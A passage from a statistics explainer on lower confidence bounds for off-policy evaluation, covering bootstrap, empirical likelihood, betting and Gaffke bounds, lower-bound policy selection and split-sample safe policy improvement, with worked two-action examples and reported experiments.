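3. Adjust the percentile for bias, using the share of the 2,000 averages that fall below the log's own average.
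4. Adjust it for skewness, using the changes in the average when each record is left out in turn.

When returns have a long upper tail, the skewness adjustment raises the percentile, so the bound is less pessimistic than the t-test's. BCa assumes that the log represents the distribution that produced it well, since resampling can only draw returns that are already in the log.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy worth less than the baseline is at most δ, and if proving this requires no assumption except that the environment obeys fixed rules. A semi-safe algorithm has the same guarantee but needs a further assumption that is false but reasonable. Their procedure is safe with the concentration inequality and semi-safe with Student's t or BCa. They defend the semi-safe versions by arguing that the assumption of an unchanging environment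 may be further from the truth than the assumption of normality. They add that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa.

How much the false assumption matters depends on the direction of the skew. A long upper tail usually makes a t-test too cautious, because the few huge returns that make the average too high also inflate the standard deviation, which lowers the bound. Rare failures have the opposite effect. Suppose a candidate behaves exactly like the behaviour policy and succeeds 99% of the time. A log of 100 records contains no failures with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Every return is then 1, the standard deviation is 0, and both Student's t and BCa give a lower bound of 1, which is above the true value of 0.99. Both methods therefore have an error rate of at least 37% instead of 5%. The range penalty in the concentration inequality prevents this. With a cut-off of 1, the inequality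 gives a bound of 0.91 even when the log contains no failures.

### An error-rate test on skewed data

Thomas and colleagues checked the three methods on samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which they chose because its long upper tail resembles that of weighted returns. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values, computed a 95% lower bound from each, and counted how often the bound wrongly exceeded the true mean. They estimated each error rate from 100,000 trials.

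The concentration inequality produced no errors at any sample size. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

An error rate of zero suggests that the bound is lower than it needs to be, because the user has allowed 5%. A normally distributed estimate would exceed the true value by more than the variance penalty only about three times in a thousand, and the bound subtracts the range penalty as well. The good result for BCa is weaker evidence than it looks, because this gamma distribution has a skewness of only 1.4 (a normal distribution has 0). The weighted returns of "always B" have a skewness of 6.4, and those of long sequences can be far more skewed. The test also contains no case like the rare failures above.

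### Empirical likelihood

Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2020), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, use the fact that importance weights must average 1 in the long run, which the three earlier methods do not use. They consider every joint distribution of weights and rewards that could have produced the log and has an average weight of 1. To test whether the policy's value could be v, they compare the highest likelihood of the log under distributions where the value is v with the highest likelihood under any of the distributions. If the first is much lower, they reject v. The lower bound is the smallest value they do not reject.

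The threshold comes from Wilks' theorem on likelihood ratios. A one-sided 95% bound rejects v if the log is less than about a quarter as likely under v as under the best-fitting distribution.

In the two-action log, the average weight can be 1 only if B records make up exactly 5% of records in the long run. The success rate of B is then the only unknown that matters, and the random number of B records in this log no longer adds noise. If the log contains the expected 50 B records, the lower bound is about 0.34, higher than the normal approximation's 0.30. The method also allows for outcomes that the log does not contain, so its lower bound stays below 1 even when every observed reward is 1.

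Wilks's theorem is exact only as the number of records goes to infinity, so this method is semi-safe by the 2015 definition. It has performed well in practice. Karampatziakis and colleagues computed 2,400 two-sided 95% intervals on logs they made from 40 classification datasets. Empirical likelihood intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.2% for normal intervals of nearly the same width. A simple interval with guaranteed coverage contained the true value 99.6% of the time but was typically 2.9 times as wide.

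### Bounds from betting

A newer family of methods has guaranteed coverage and needs neither a cut-off nor a largest possible weight. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, develop one for logged data. Suppose we want to test whether the policy's value could be as low as ν. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the log record by record. Before each record, the gambler stakes a fraction β of the current wealth. After a weighted return X, the wealth is multiplied by

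1 − β + βX/ν.

If the policy's value is ν, then X/ν averages 1 and so does the multiplier. The game is fair whatever fractions the gambler chooses, as long as each choice uses only earlier records. The wealth can't become negative, because X is never negative. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a gambler who turns 1 into 20 has good evidence that the value is higher than ν.

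A smaller ν makes every multiplier larger, so the gambler's final wealth is higher. The lower bound is the smallest ν at which final wealth is no more than 20. It can exceed the true value only if final wealth is more than 20 when ν equals the true value, which is unlikely because the game is fair at that ν.

For "always B" with a constant stake of 1%, each record without a B success multiplies the wealth by 0.99. If we test ν = 0.10, each B success multiplies it by 0.99 + 0.01 × 20/0.10 = 2.99, and the final wealth is about 2.7 million, so 0.10 is clearly too low. If we test ν = 0.45, each B success multiplies the wealth by only 1.43, and the final wealth is 0.18. The final wealth is 20 at ν ≈ 0.26, which is the lower bound for this stake.

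A stake of 1% happens to be nearly ideal for this log, but the gambler had to choose it in advance. Ryu and colleagues avoid the choice by dividing the initial wealth among all possible constant stakes and betting each share separately, a strategy called Cover's universal portfolio. The total is always at least the wealth of the best constant stake divided by √(π(n + 1)). With 1,000 records the divisor is 56, so ν is certain to be rejected as too low if the best constant stake turns 1 into 20 × 56 = 1,120. This gives a lower bound of about 0.18 for "always B", well below 0.26 but far above the concentration inequality's 0.02.

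Betting suits returns with a long upper tail because wealth is a product, so a huge return multiplies it only once. In an average, the same return can outweigh all the other records together. The method also has no range penalty. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why this is useful with a trial that gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for the new treatment are 5, but a bound that depends on the largest possible weight would have to use 1,000.

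Ryu and colleagues prove that, if the weighted returns have finite variance, their bound approaches the true value about as fast as a standard error shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also simulated a log of 10,000 records in which the behaviour policy almost never took one of two actions in the rarer situations, so the weighted returns had an infinite fourth moment. A bound built from the sample mean and variance jumped whenever a rare, heavily weighted record arrived, while the betting bound remained stable.

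### An exact bound for independent records

In 2005 Gaffke proposed a bound that seemed very tight, but nobody could prove its coverage until Vlassis and Thomas (2026) did so in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. The bound requires only that the weighted returns be independent and non-negative.

The procedure adds one imaginary record with a return of zero to the log. It gives the n + 1 records random shares that sum to 1, with every possible division equally likely, and averages the returns weighted by those shares. After many repetitions with new shares, the fifth percentile of the averages is the 95% lower bound. The procedure resembles a bootstrap, but the imaginary zero lowers the bound and protects against logs that happen to contain no failures. In the example with 100 successes, it gives 0.97, while BCa gives 1.

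For data with only two possible values, such as the weighted returns of "always B", Gaffke's bound is the same as the classical exact bound for a binomial proportion, which is about 0.31 here. The concentration inequality's bound of 0.02 was therefore low mostly because the inequality is loose, and requiring a guarantee lowers the bound very little in this case.

| Method | 95% lower bound for "always B" | Guaranteed coverage |
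|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −0.32 | yes |
| Concentration inequality, cut-off 20 | 0.02 | yes |
| Betting, all constant stakes | 0.18 | yes |
| Student's t | 0.30 | no |
| Gaffke's bound | 0.31 | yes |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.34 | no |

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, show more generally that for independent records Gaffke's bound is never looser than the bound from betting a constant stake, even if the best stake is chosen in hindsight without penalty. For data of known range, they prove that the two-sided version becomes as narrow as the normal interval in large samples, and in their simulations it was the narrowest of the intervals they compared. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides free Python and R software that computes this interval from a count of each distinct value.

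The records may not be independent if the behaviour policy was learning while it collected the log, since later action probabilities then depend on earlier rewards. In that case, betting bounds are still guaranteed to hold, but Gaffke's bound is not. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) removes much of the disadvantage of betting for data of known range. Its interval remains valid under this kind of dependence and, when the records are independent, is as narrow as the normal interval in large samples.

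Betting also allows an analyst to keep checking the bound as data arrive. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe the temptation to respond to an inconclusive bound by collecting more records until it is high enough. Each new computation is another chance for the bound to land above the policy's true value. In the advertising study, Thomas and colleagues judged the improvement at 2 million trajectories too small to justify the cost of deployment, so they added 3 million more and computed the bound again. Each bound was valid at 95% on its own, but the chance that at least one of the two was too high could be as much as 10%. Ville's inequality applies to the gambler's wealth at every point in the log, so an analyst who uses the betting bound of Ryu and colleagues can check it after every record and stop at any time,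 with a total error probability of at most 5%.

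## Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound

An analyst who computes a lower bound for each of several candidates and picks the highest meets the optimizer's curse again, because the highest bound is also the one most likely to be too high. The remedy is to demand slightly more confidence from each bound. If there are N candidates, all fixed before anyone looks at the log, the procedure is:

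1. Divide δ by N.
2. Compute a lower confidence bound for each candidate with error probability δ/N.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest bound, and report that bound.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents lower-bound selection as the reverse of a well-known rule for systems that can experiment. Such a system adds the uncertainty to each estimate, which leads it to try poorly known actions and learn about them. Someone with a fixed log cannot learn anything more by choosing a poorly known action, so lower-bound selection subtracts the uncertainty instead.

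### The bound on the chosen policy

The division by N comes from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several errors is at most the sum of their chances. Each bound is too high with probability at most δ/N, so the chance that any of the N bounds is too high is at most N × δ/N = δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every candidate is worth at least its bound. That includes the chosen candidate s, so

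Vₛ ≥ Lₛ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The errors need not be independent, and it makes no difference how the analyst chose s.

In the two-action log, suppose the analyst doesn't divide the 5% error probability between the two policies and gives each an ordinary 95% normal lower bound. The higher bound exceeds its policy's true value in about 8% of logs. In about 5% of logs, the analyst chooses "always A" with a bound that is too high, and in another 3%, "always B". With a 97.5% bound for each policy, the total falls to about 4%, which is within the 5% allowed.

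The margin subtracted from each estimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, N. Under a normal approximation with δ = 0.05, it is 1.64 standard errors for one policy, 1.96 for two, 2.58 for ten, 3.29 for 100 and 3.89 for 1,000. But N has to include every candidate the analyst considered, even those dropped after a glance at their estimates.

### How far the chosen policy can fall short

Let t be the truly best candidate. When all the bounds hold,

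Vₜ − Vₛ ≤ Vₜ − Lₛ ≤ Vₜ − Lₜ.

The first step holds because Vₛ ≥ Lₛ, and the second because s has the highest lower bound, so Lₛ ≥ Lₜ. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives this argument and concludes that lower-bound selection loses value only by underestimating the best policy.

Most bounds have the form Lᵢ = V̂ᵢ − uᵢ, where the width uᵢ is the amount subtracted from the estimate. If the estimate for t is too low by no more than uₜ, then

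Vₜ − Lₜ = (Vₜ − V̂ₜ) + uₜ ≤ 2uₜ.

The chosen policy is therefore worth at most 2uₜ less than the best candidate. Unlike the first result, this bound also requires V̂ₜ to be at most uₜ below the true value. If errors in either direction are equally likely, this requirement fails with probability at most δ/N, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ/N.

Now let g be the policy with the highest estimate. If no estimate is off by more than its width, then

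Vₜ ≤ V̂ₜ + uₜ ≤ V̂_g + uₜ ≤ V_g + u_g + uₜ,

and the shortfall of greedy selection is at most uₜ + u_g. The second width belongs to whichever policy greedy selection picked, and a search for the highest estimate tends to pick a noisy one. In the two-action log, with 97.5% bounds, the widths are 0.033 for "always A" and 0.184 for "always B". The guarantee for lower-bound selection is a shortfall of at most 0.065, while greedy selection could fall short by 0.216 if it picks B. Neither figure rules out choosing B, which is only 0.05 worse than A. If B were worth 0.30 and its width were the same, the first guarantee would rule it out and the second would not.

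The same proof works with any candidate c in place of t, so the chosen policy is worth at least V_c − 2u_c for every candidate c. When the log has little data on the best candidate, that candidate's width is large and the rule may well choose another, but the chosen policy will still be nearly as good as every candidate that the log covers well.

More data does not necessarily make greedy selection reliable. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions worth 1 and 0, where each reward has normal noise with standard deviation 1 and only one record in the log is of the worse action. As the log grows, the estimate for the better action approaches 1, but the estimate for the worse action is still that single reward, which exceeds 1 about 16% of the time. Greedy selection therefore chooses the worse action in about 16% of logs, however long they are. For an action with nᵢ records, Chen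 and colleagues use the width √(2 ln(4N/δ)/nᵢ). With δ = 0.05, the width for the single record is 3.2, so the worse action is chosen only if its reward exceeds about 4.2, which happens in fewer than one log in 50,000.

With these widths, the shortfall of lower-bound selection is at most 2√(2 ln(4N/δ)/nₜ). This bound depends on the number of records of the best action, nₜ, but not on the number of records of any other action. The number of candidates, N, appears only inside the logarithm.

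### When the two rules choose alike

If every candidate has the same width u, subtracting u from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. Lower-bound selection then picks the same policy as greedy selection in every log, though its value estimate is lower by u. Lower-bound selection can improve the choice only when widths differ.

In the two-action log they differ a great deal. With 95% normal bounds, "always B" wins only if its estimate leads by more than the difference between the widths,

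1.645 × (0.094 − 0.017) ≈ 0.127.

The estimated difference, B minus A, averages −0.05 and has a standard error of 0.098, so

P(B has the higher bound) ≈ Φ(−(0.05 + 0.127)/0.098) ≈ 0.035.

Lower-bound selection picks the worse policy in about 3.5% of logs, compared with 30% for greedy selection. The average true value of the chosen policy rises from 0.485 to 0.498, close to the 0.50 from always choosing A. Dividing δ by two lowers the error rate to about 2%.

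If the behaviour policy had taken each action half the time, the widths would have been almost the same, and lower-bound selection and greedy selection would each have picked B in about 13% of logs.

Dividing δ matters more when many of the alternatives have little data. In the example where the behaviour policy takes A half the time and each of ten worse actions 5% of the time, greedy selection picks one of the ten in more than 90% of logs. Selection by ordinary 95% bounds still picks one in about 40% of logs, because any of the ten noisy estimates can be very high by chance. Dividing δ by eleven reduces this to about 11%.

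### A test on classification data

Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the rule with a lower bound built on the self-normalized estimate. With probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ, the value of a policy is at least

B(V̂ − ε) − √(x/(2n)),

where x sets the confidence level and negative results count as zero. The term ε allows for noise in the estimate. It depends on how much of the total weight each record carries, and on how that share could change if the behaviour policy chose its action afresh. The factor B is at most 1 and corrects for the bias from dividing by the sum of the weights. It equals 1 when the candidate is the behaviour policy itself and gets smaller as the two policies diverge. The last term allows for the chance that the logged situations are not typical. For N candidates, the union bound replaces x with x + ln N.

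The bound needs no cut-off, but ε and B have no simple formula. The analyst estimates them by repeatedly drawing new actions from the behaviour policy for the logged situations. This requires knowing that policy's probability for every action, not only for the recorded ones. The theorem also assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns 1 and all others earn 0. Kuzborskij and colleagues found a mistake in their original proof of the bias correction and published a corrected proof, which did not change the experimental results.

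Classification data fit this assumption. The situation is the item to classify, the action is the label that a policy assigns, and the reward is 1 if the label is correct. The behaviour policy usually gave the correct label, except for two labels that it systematically got wrong. The three candidates were an ideal policy that always favoured the correct label and two policies trained on logged data, one to maximize the plain importance-sampling estimate and the other to maximize the self-normalized estimate.

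Kuzborskij and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the candidates. One bound used smoothed importance weights, with a small constant added to the denominator to prevent enormous weights. Another used a doubly robust estimate, which combines a model of the rewards with importance weights that correct the model's errors. They also ranked the candidates by a doubly robust point estimate alone, and by empirical likelihood. The table shows the average reward of the chosen policy on separate test data over ten trials. A dash means the bound was too loose to choose any policy.

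| Dataset (records) | Self-normalized bound | Smoothed-weight bound | Doubly robust bound | Doubly robust point estimate | Empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (5,000) | 1.00 | 0.71 | – | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Synthetic (10,000) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic (20,000) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Yeast (1,484) | 0.90 | 0.91 | – | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| PageBlok (5,473) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
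| OptDigits (5,620) | 0.91 | 0.72 | – | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| SatImage (6,435) | 0.91 | 0.70 | – | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| isolet (7,797) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| PenDigits (10,992) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Letter (20,000) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| kropt (28,056) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Choosing by the self-normalized bound did as well as the best available choice on the synthetic data and scored 0.90 or 0.91 on all eight real datasets. On isolet, choosing by the doubly robust point estimate scored only 0.21. A bound based on Chebyshev's inequality was too loose to use for choosing a policy on the synthetic data or on seven of the eight real datasets.

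The results are strong, but the task was unusually easy because one candidate was ideal by design, and a method scored well by recognizing it. A team comparing several revisions of one system would have candidates much closer in value. Kuzborskij and colleagues also changed the error probability δ during the study. They set it to 0.01, found that every bound was vacuous on OptDigits and SatImage, and raised it to 0.05 for those two datasets. This is a reasonable way to get a result to report, but an analyst who adjusts δ after seeing the bounds no longer has the guarantee at either level.

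Choosing by a loose bound can also give worse results than choosing by a point estimate. With 5,000 synthetic records, the smoothed-weight bound scored 0.71 and the doubly robust point estimate scored 0.90. Even with 20,000 records, the point estimate was slightly ahead of both looser bounds. This can happen because the guarantee proved above depends on the bound's width for the best candidate. If that width exceeds the differences between candidates, the guarantee holds whichever one is chosen.

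Kuzborskij and colleagues conclude that selection should use confidence bounds. They group empirical likelihood with the point estimates that did badly, although the score they took from it was the lower end of its confidence interval. In a separate synthetic test, this lower bound was close to the true value on average, but it varied a lot between logs and exceeded the true value too often when δ was small, whereas the self-normalized bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions. The poor scores for empirical likelihood are therefore evidence against using a bound whose coverage holds only in very large samples, at least with logs like these, and not evidence that point estimates choose badly.

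### Putting the penalty inside the estimate

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, found a bound that needs no separate width for each policy. Let Xᵢ = wᵢrᵢ be the weighted reward of record i. Their estimate is

V̂_λ = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + λXᵢ)/λ,

where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. For small weighted rewards, ln(1 + λX)/λ is nearly X. For large ones it is much smaller, approximately X − λX²/2 at first, so a policy whose estimate rests on a few heavily weighted records loses the most.

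A short calculation turns this estimate into a lower bound. The average of 1 + λX is 1 + λV, which is at most exp(λV). For independent records, the product of all n factors 1 + λXᵢ therefore averages at most exp(nλV). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its average divided by δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ

V ≥ V̂_λ − ln(1/δ)/(λn).

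The amount subtracted here is the same for every policy, so ranking the candidates by their lower bounds gives the same order as ranking them by V̂_λ. Dividing δ by N changes only the reported bound. This is the equal-width case again, except that the estimate already contains a penalty for noise.

One value of λ that Sakhi and colleagues use in their tests is 1/√n, which is about 0.032 for the two-action log. With this λ, each success of B counts as 15.5 instead of 20, and each success of A counts as 1.04 instead of 1.05. The estimates average 0.49 for "always A" and 0.35 for "always B". B would need about 32 successes to come out ahead, compared with an expected 22 or 23. B comes out ahead in about 4% of logs, close to the result for normal bounds.

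The new logarithmic bound is also much tighter than the self-normalized one. On the kropt data with 256 records, the self-normalized bound was zero, while the logarithmic bound was 36% below the true value. With 16,384 records, the self-normalized bound was 26% below the true value and the logarithmic bound was 3.5% below.

Sakhi and colleagues tested selection in 110 scenarios, with ten random repetitions on each of 11 classification datasets. The candidates were the behaviour policy, an ideal policy and two policies trained on the log. Rewards were noisy, so the correct label earned 1 only 80% of the time. Point estimates sometimes picked a policy worse than the behaviour policy, but the lower bounds never did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy more often than the other bounds, and about as often as the self-normalized point estimate. Including the behaviour policy probably helped,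 because the rule could fall back on a well-measured option. Like the earlier test, this one is limited by having an ideal policy among the candidates.

The parameter λ is a nuisance. The guarantee for selection is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

λS + 2 ln(2N/δ)/(λn),

where S is the average of X²/(1 + λX) for the best candidate. The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the ideal λ depends on how large the best candidate's weighted rewards are, which nobody knows in advance.

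The betting bound of Ryu and colleagues needs no such choice. They prove that choosing the candidate with the highest betting bound gives a shortfall of roughly the best candidate's standard error times a factor that grows slowly with n and N. Their guarantee depends on the variance of the best candidate's weighted rewards, while the guarantee for logarithmic smoothing depends on something closer to the mean square of those rewards. The difference is greatest for a policy that reliably earns high rewards. If a candidate matches the behaviour policy and always earns 1, the variance is 0 and the mean square is 1.

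The guarantee is more useful for showing how the shortfall shrinks than for calculating it. In the two-action log with δ = 0.05, the formula limits the shortfall to at most 0.39, but the real difference between the policies is only 0.05.

Ryu and colleagues also ran a test closer to practical use. They trained 48 policies on logged data, using six learning methods with eight settings each, and then used each of three bounds at δ = 0.1 to choose among them. They repeated this 50 times on three datasets, using 1%, 10% or all of the data, and measured the improvement over a policy trained on the plain importance-sampling estimate. With 1% of the PenDigits data, the improvement was 44% for the betting bound, 41% for the concentration inequality with a variance and a range penalty, and 35% for logarithmic smoothing. With more data, the three were usually close. Logarithmic smoothing was ahead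 in a few cases, but the betting bound was always the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

None of these 48 candidates was designed to be ideal, so the test is more realistic than the previous two. But it compared lower bounds only with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them gained over greedy selection. The results do suggest that a loose bound can still be useful for ranking, since the concentration inequality did nearly as well as the betting bound, although it was much looser for "always B".

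### Choosing from infinitely many policies

A learning algorithm usually searches over infinitely many policies with adjustable parameters, and dividing δ equally among them would leave no error probability for any of them. But the two proofs above require only that all the bounds hold at once. Both results therefore follow directly from a uniform bound, which holds for every policy in a class simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

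An infinite class of policies may behave much like a finite one. Suppose each policy takes action B for users above some age and A for everyone else. There are infinitely many possible cut-off ages, but in a log of 1,000 users they produce at most 1,001 different sets of actions. Two policies that agree on the logged users can still differ on future ones, so the proof takes some extra work, but the penalty is close to that for a finite list of about 1,000 policies.

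*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) measures the size of a policy class by its Natarajan dimension. This is the largest number of situations that can each be assigned two different actions so that the class contains a policy for every combination of choices. The age rule has dimension 1. A class that can pick either of two actions separately in each of 100 groups has dimension 100.

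The penalty for such flexibility can be large. In the earlier example of choosing separately for 100 groups, each group's estimate had a standard error of σ, and the average overestimate was 0.56σ. Each policy's estimate has a standard error of 0.1σ, and a 95% normal lower bound that holds for all 2¹⁰⁰ policies subtracts about 11.7 of these standard errors, or 1.17σ. This is about twice the average overestimate. Because the same amount is subtracted from every policy's estimate, the choice of policy stays the same.

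Wan and colleagues explain that lower-bound methods, even with uniform bounds, need good data only on the best policy, whereas greedy methods need it on every policy. They also handle candidates that, in some situations, take an action the behaviour policy never took there. An earlier method gave such a candidate a bound of minus infinity, however rare those situations were. Wan and colleagues assume the worst possible reward in those situations and use the data from the others.

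PAC-Bayes bounds take another approach and charge some policies more than others. The analyst chooses a probability distribution P over policies before seeing the data. The learning algorithm then chooses another distribution Q, and the resulting policy picks its actions by drawing from Q. In the version that Sakhi and colleagues derive for a variant of logarithmic smoothing, the value of this policy is at least

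V̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn)

for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. If P gives equal probability to N candidates and Q puts everything on one of them, the divergence is ln N and the penalty becomes ln(N/δ)/(λn), exactly as under the union bound.

In practice P usually corresponds to the behaviour policy, so the penalty grows as the learned policy moves away from the behaviour policy. P must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. In his experiments, Aouali trained the behaviour policy on 5% of the data, built P from that policy, and used the other 95% to learn the new policy.

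Sakhi and colleagues maximized their lower bound directly in 200 scenarios. They measured improvement as a share of the gap between the behaviour policy and a perfect one. The lower bound on improvement averaged 26%, and the learned policies' actual improvement averaged 37%.

For sequences of decisions, Chen and colleagues describe a method that applies a penalty at every step. It estimates from the log how each action changes the state, then subtracts a penalty from the value of each action in each state, which is larger for actions the log rarely contains in that state. It then chooses the policy with the highest penalized value. They prove that this value is, with high probability, a lower bound on the policy's true value. The number of records needed depends on how well the log covers the states and actions of the best policy, and poor coverage elsewhere does not increase it.

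### Predicted and actual clicks

The tests on classification data mostly measure whether a rule picks a good policy. Simulated recommendations can also show how far the predicted reward is from the actual reward. In RecoGym, an open-source simulator of an online shop, the experimenter knows the true probability of a click on every item. In one series of simulations, a regression model learned click probabilities from about 800,000 logged recommendations. One rule then recommended to each user the item with the highest predicted probability, and the other recommended the item with the highest lower quantile, a cautious figure based on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

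In the hardest case there were 250 items, and the behaviour policy recommended only items that the user had already viewed. Choosing the items with the highest predictions gave a click rate of 1.6%, while the model had predicted about 6.8% for them. On the logged data the model's predictions were slightly too low on average, so the overestimate came from choosing the highest ones. With a suitable quantile, choosing by the highest lower bound eliminated this overestimate and raised the click rate by 28%.

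Finding that quantile required a simulator. More caution always lowered the predictions, and too much made them lower than the actual click rate. These quantiles also came from a statistical model of clicks and, unlike the bounds above, have no guaranteed error rate.

When the behaviour policy recommended items completely at random, the model's uncertainty was about the same for all of them. The cautious rule then made the predictions more accurate but had no significant effect on the click rate, as expected when the widths are equal.

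## Searching on one part of the data and testing on the rest

A uniform bound subtracts enough to cover every policy that the search could have chosen, and for a flexible class this can be more than any realistic gain. An analyst can avoid most of this penalty by searching on one part of the log and testing the result on the rest. Thomas and colleagues call their version high-confidence policy improvement. The user chooses δ and a baseline, which is the lowest acceptable value for a new policy and is usually the value of the current one. The procedure has four steps:

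1. Put one fifth of the trajectories into a search set and the other four fifths into a test set.
2. Use the search set to find a single candidate policy.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound for the candidate from the test set, with error probability δ.
4. Return the candidate if its bound reaches the baseline. Otherwise return "no solution found" and keep the current policy.

The last two steps, the safety test, can compute the bound with the concentration inequality, Student's t or the bootstrap, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that bound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same steps to language models, with an upper bound on unsafe behaviour in place of the lower bound on the return.

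### Why the test needs fresh data

Suppose an analyst tests two policies on the whole log with δ = 0.05 and adopts one that passes. If both policies are worse than the baseline, the analyst makes an error whenever either passes, which can happen in up to 2δ = 10% of logs. If 100 policies are slightly worse than the baseline and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes in 99.4% of logs. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

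Testing only the policy with the highest lower bound doesn't help, because the highest bound reaches the baseline whenever any bound does. Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments and found error rates far above δ.

With a split, the search set determines the candidate c before the test set plays any part. The test set is then fresh data about one fixed policy. The procedure returns a bad policy only if

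V_c < baseline ≤ L_c,

where L_c is the bound from the test set. This requires L_c to be above V_c, which has probability at most δ whatever the search set contained. The overall error probability is therefore also at most δ. The number of policies in the search doesn't matter, and neither does the search method.

The argument fails if the test data influence the candidate or the way the analyst scores it. *StepCOPS* (2026), which describes a related method for choosing language-model policies, lists what the analyst must fix beforehand, including the candidates, the cut-offs for large weights, the tuning parameters, the preprocessing and the rule for breaking ties. An analyst who sees a disappointing bound and tries another cut-off on the same test set is running a second test.

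The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad policy, so a procedure that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy it. Thomas later renamed the method "safe policy improvement" because the original name wrongly implied that the method would produce an improvement with high confidence.

### Searching for a candidate that will pass

A policy that looks excellent on a few records will probably fail the safety test, so the search estimates whether each policy will pass. It computes the policy's lower bound from the returns in the search set, but uses the number of returns in the test set as the sample size.

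The candidate is the policy with the highest estimated value among those whose predicted bound reaches the baseline. Thomas and colleagues use the self-normalized estimate for this value. If no policy's predicted bound reaches the baseline, the candidate is the policy with the highest predicted bound.

The search uses the lower bound only as a threshold and picks the policy with the highest estimate among those predicted to pass. Suppose the baseline is 0.50, one policy has an estimate of 0.70 and a predicted bound of 0.52, and another has an estimate of 0.60 and a predicted bound of 0.56. The search chooses the first policy, while lower-bound selection would choose the second. The earlier limit on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one therefore doesn't apply, and the only guarantee concerns the baseline. Picking the highest estimate also exposes the candidate's estimate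 on the search set to the optimizer's curse.

An analyst can still rank policies by their lower bounds during the search. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) did this for offers on two banks' websites. They trained a policy repeatedly on one set of visitors, kept the version with the highest lower bound on a second set, and computed its final bound on a third. The second and third sets contained only visitors who had seen random offers, so every offer appeared in the data.

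In the two-action log, the split gives 200 records for the search and 800 for the test. Suppose the user will accept any policy worth at least 0.40, and that "always A" and "always B" both meet this threshold. The search set contains about ten records of B. If six of them are successes, "always B" has an estimate of 0.60 and a predicted bound just above 0.40. "Always A" has an estimate of about 0.50 and a predicted bound of about 0.47. Both predicted bounds are above 0.40, so the search picks "always B" for its higher estimate. "Always B" becomes the candidate in about a fifth of logs, and then passes the test only about one time in ten. When it fails, the procedure returns "no solution found", although "always A" would almost certainly have passed.

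To make this kind of overfitting less likely, Thomas and colleagues can restrict the search to policies near an initial policy π₀:

μ(a|x) = α π(a|x) + (1 − α) π₀(a|x).

With α = 0.5, an action that π₀ takes with probability 0.4 must keep a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. This limit helps most with long sequences. In the earlier example of 20-step trajectories, an equal mixture of the candidate and the behaviour policy takes the favoured action with probability 0.625 instead of 0.75. A thousand trajectories then have an effective sample size of about 300 instead of 12.

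A small α makes the estimates more reliable but excludes policies far from π₀, which may be the best ones. The procedure chooses α by cross-validation within the search set. It divides the set into up to 20 parts. For each part, it searches on the others and scores the resulting mixture on the part left out. It then keeps the α with the best average score and searches again on the whole search set.

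### One test compared with a union bound

Under a normal approximation, a union bound over 100 candidates subtracts 3.29 standard errors from an estimate made on the whole log. A single test on four fifths of the log subtracts 1.645/√0.8 = 1.84 of those whole-log standard errors, regardless of how many candidates the search considered. But the search uses only the remaining fifth of the data, so its standard errors are √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large and it tends to find a worse candidate.

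Comparing 3.29 with 1.84 is also misleading because the two methods start from different estimates. The union bound subtracts its margin from the highest estimate, which selection has inflated, while the safety test subtracts its margin from a fresh estimate. Suppose 100 candidates have independent, equally noisy estimates, and their true values are normally distributed. The table shows each method's average lower bound for the policy it picks, relative to the value of an average candidate. All figures are in standard errors on the whole log.

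| Standard deviation of true values | Union bound, whole log | One test on four fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.78 | −1.84 |
| 1 | 0.26 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 4.19 |
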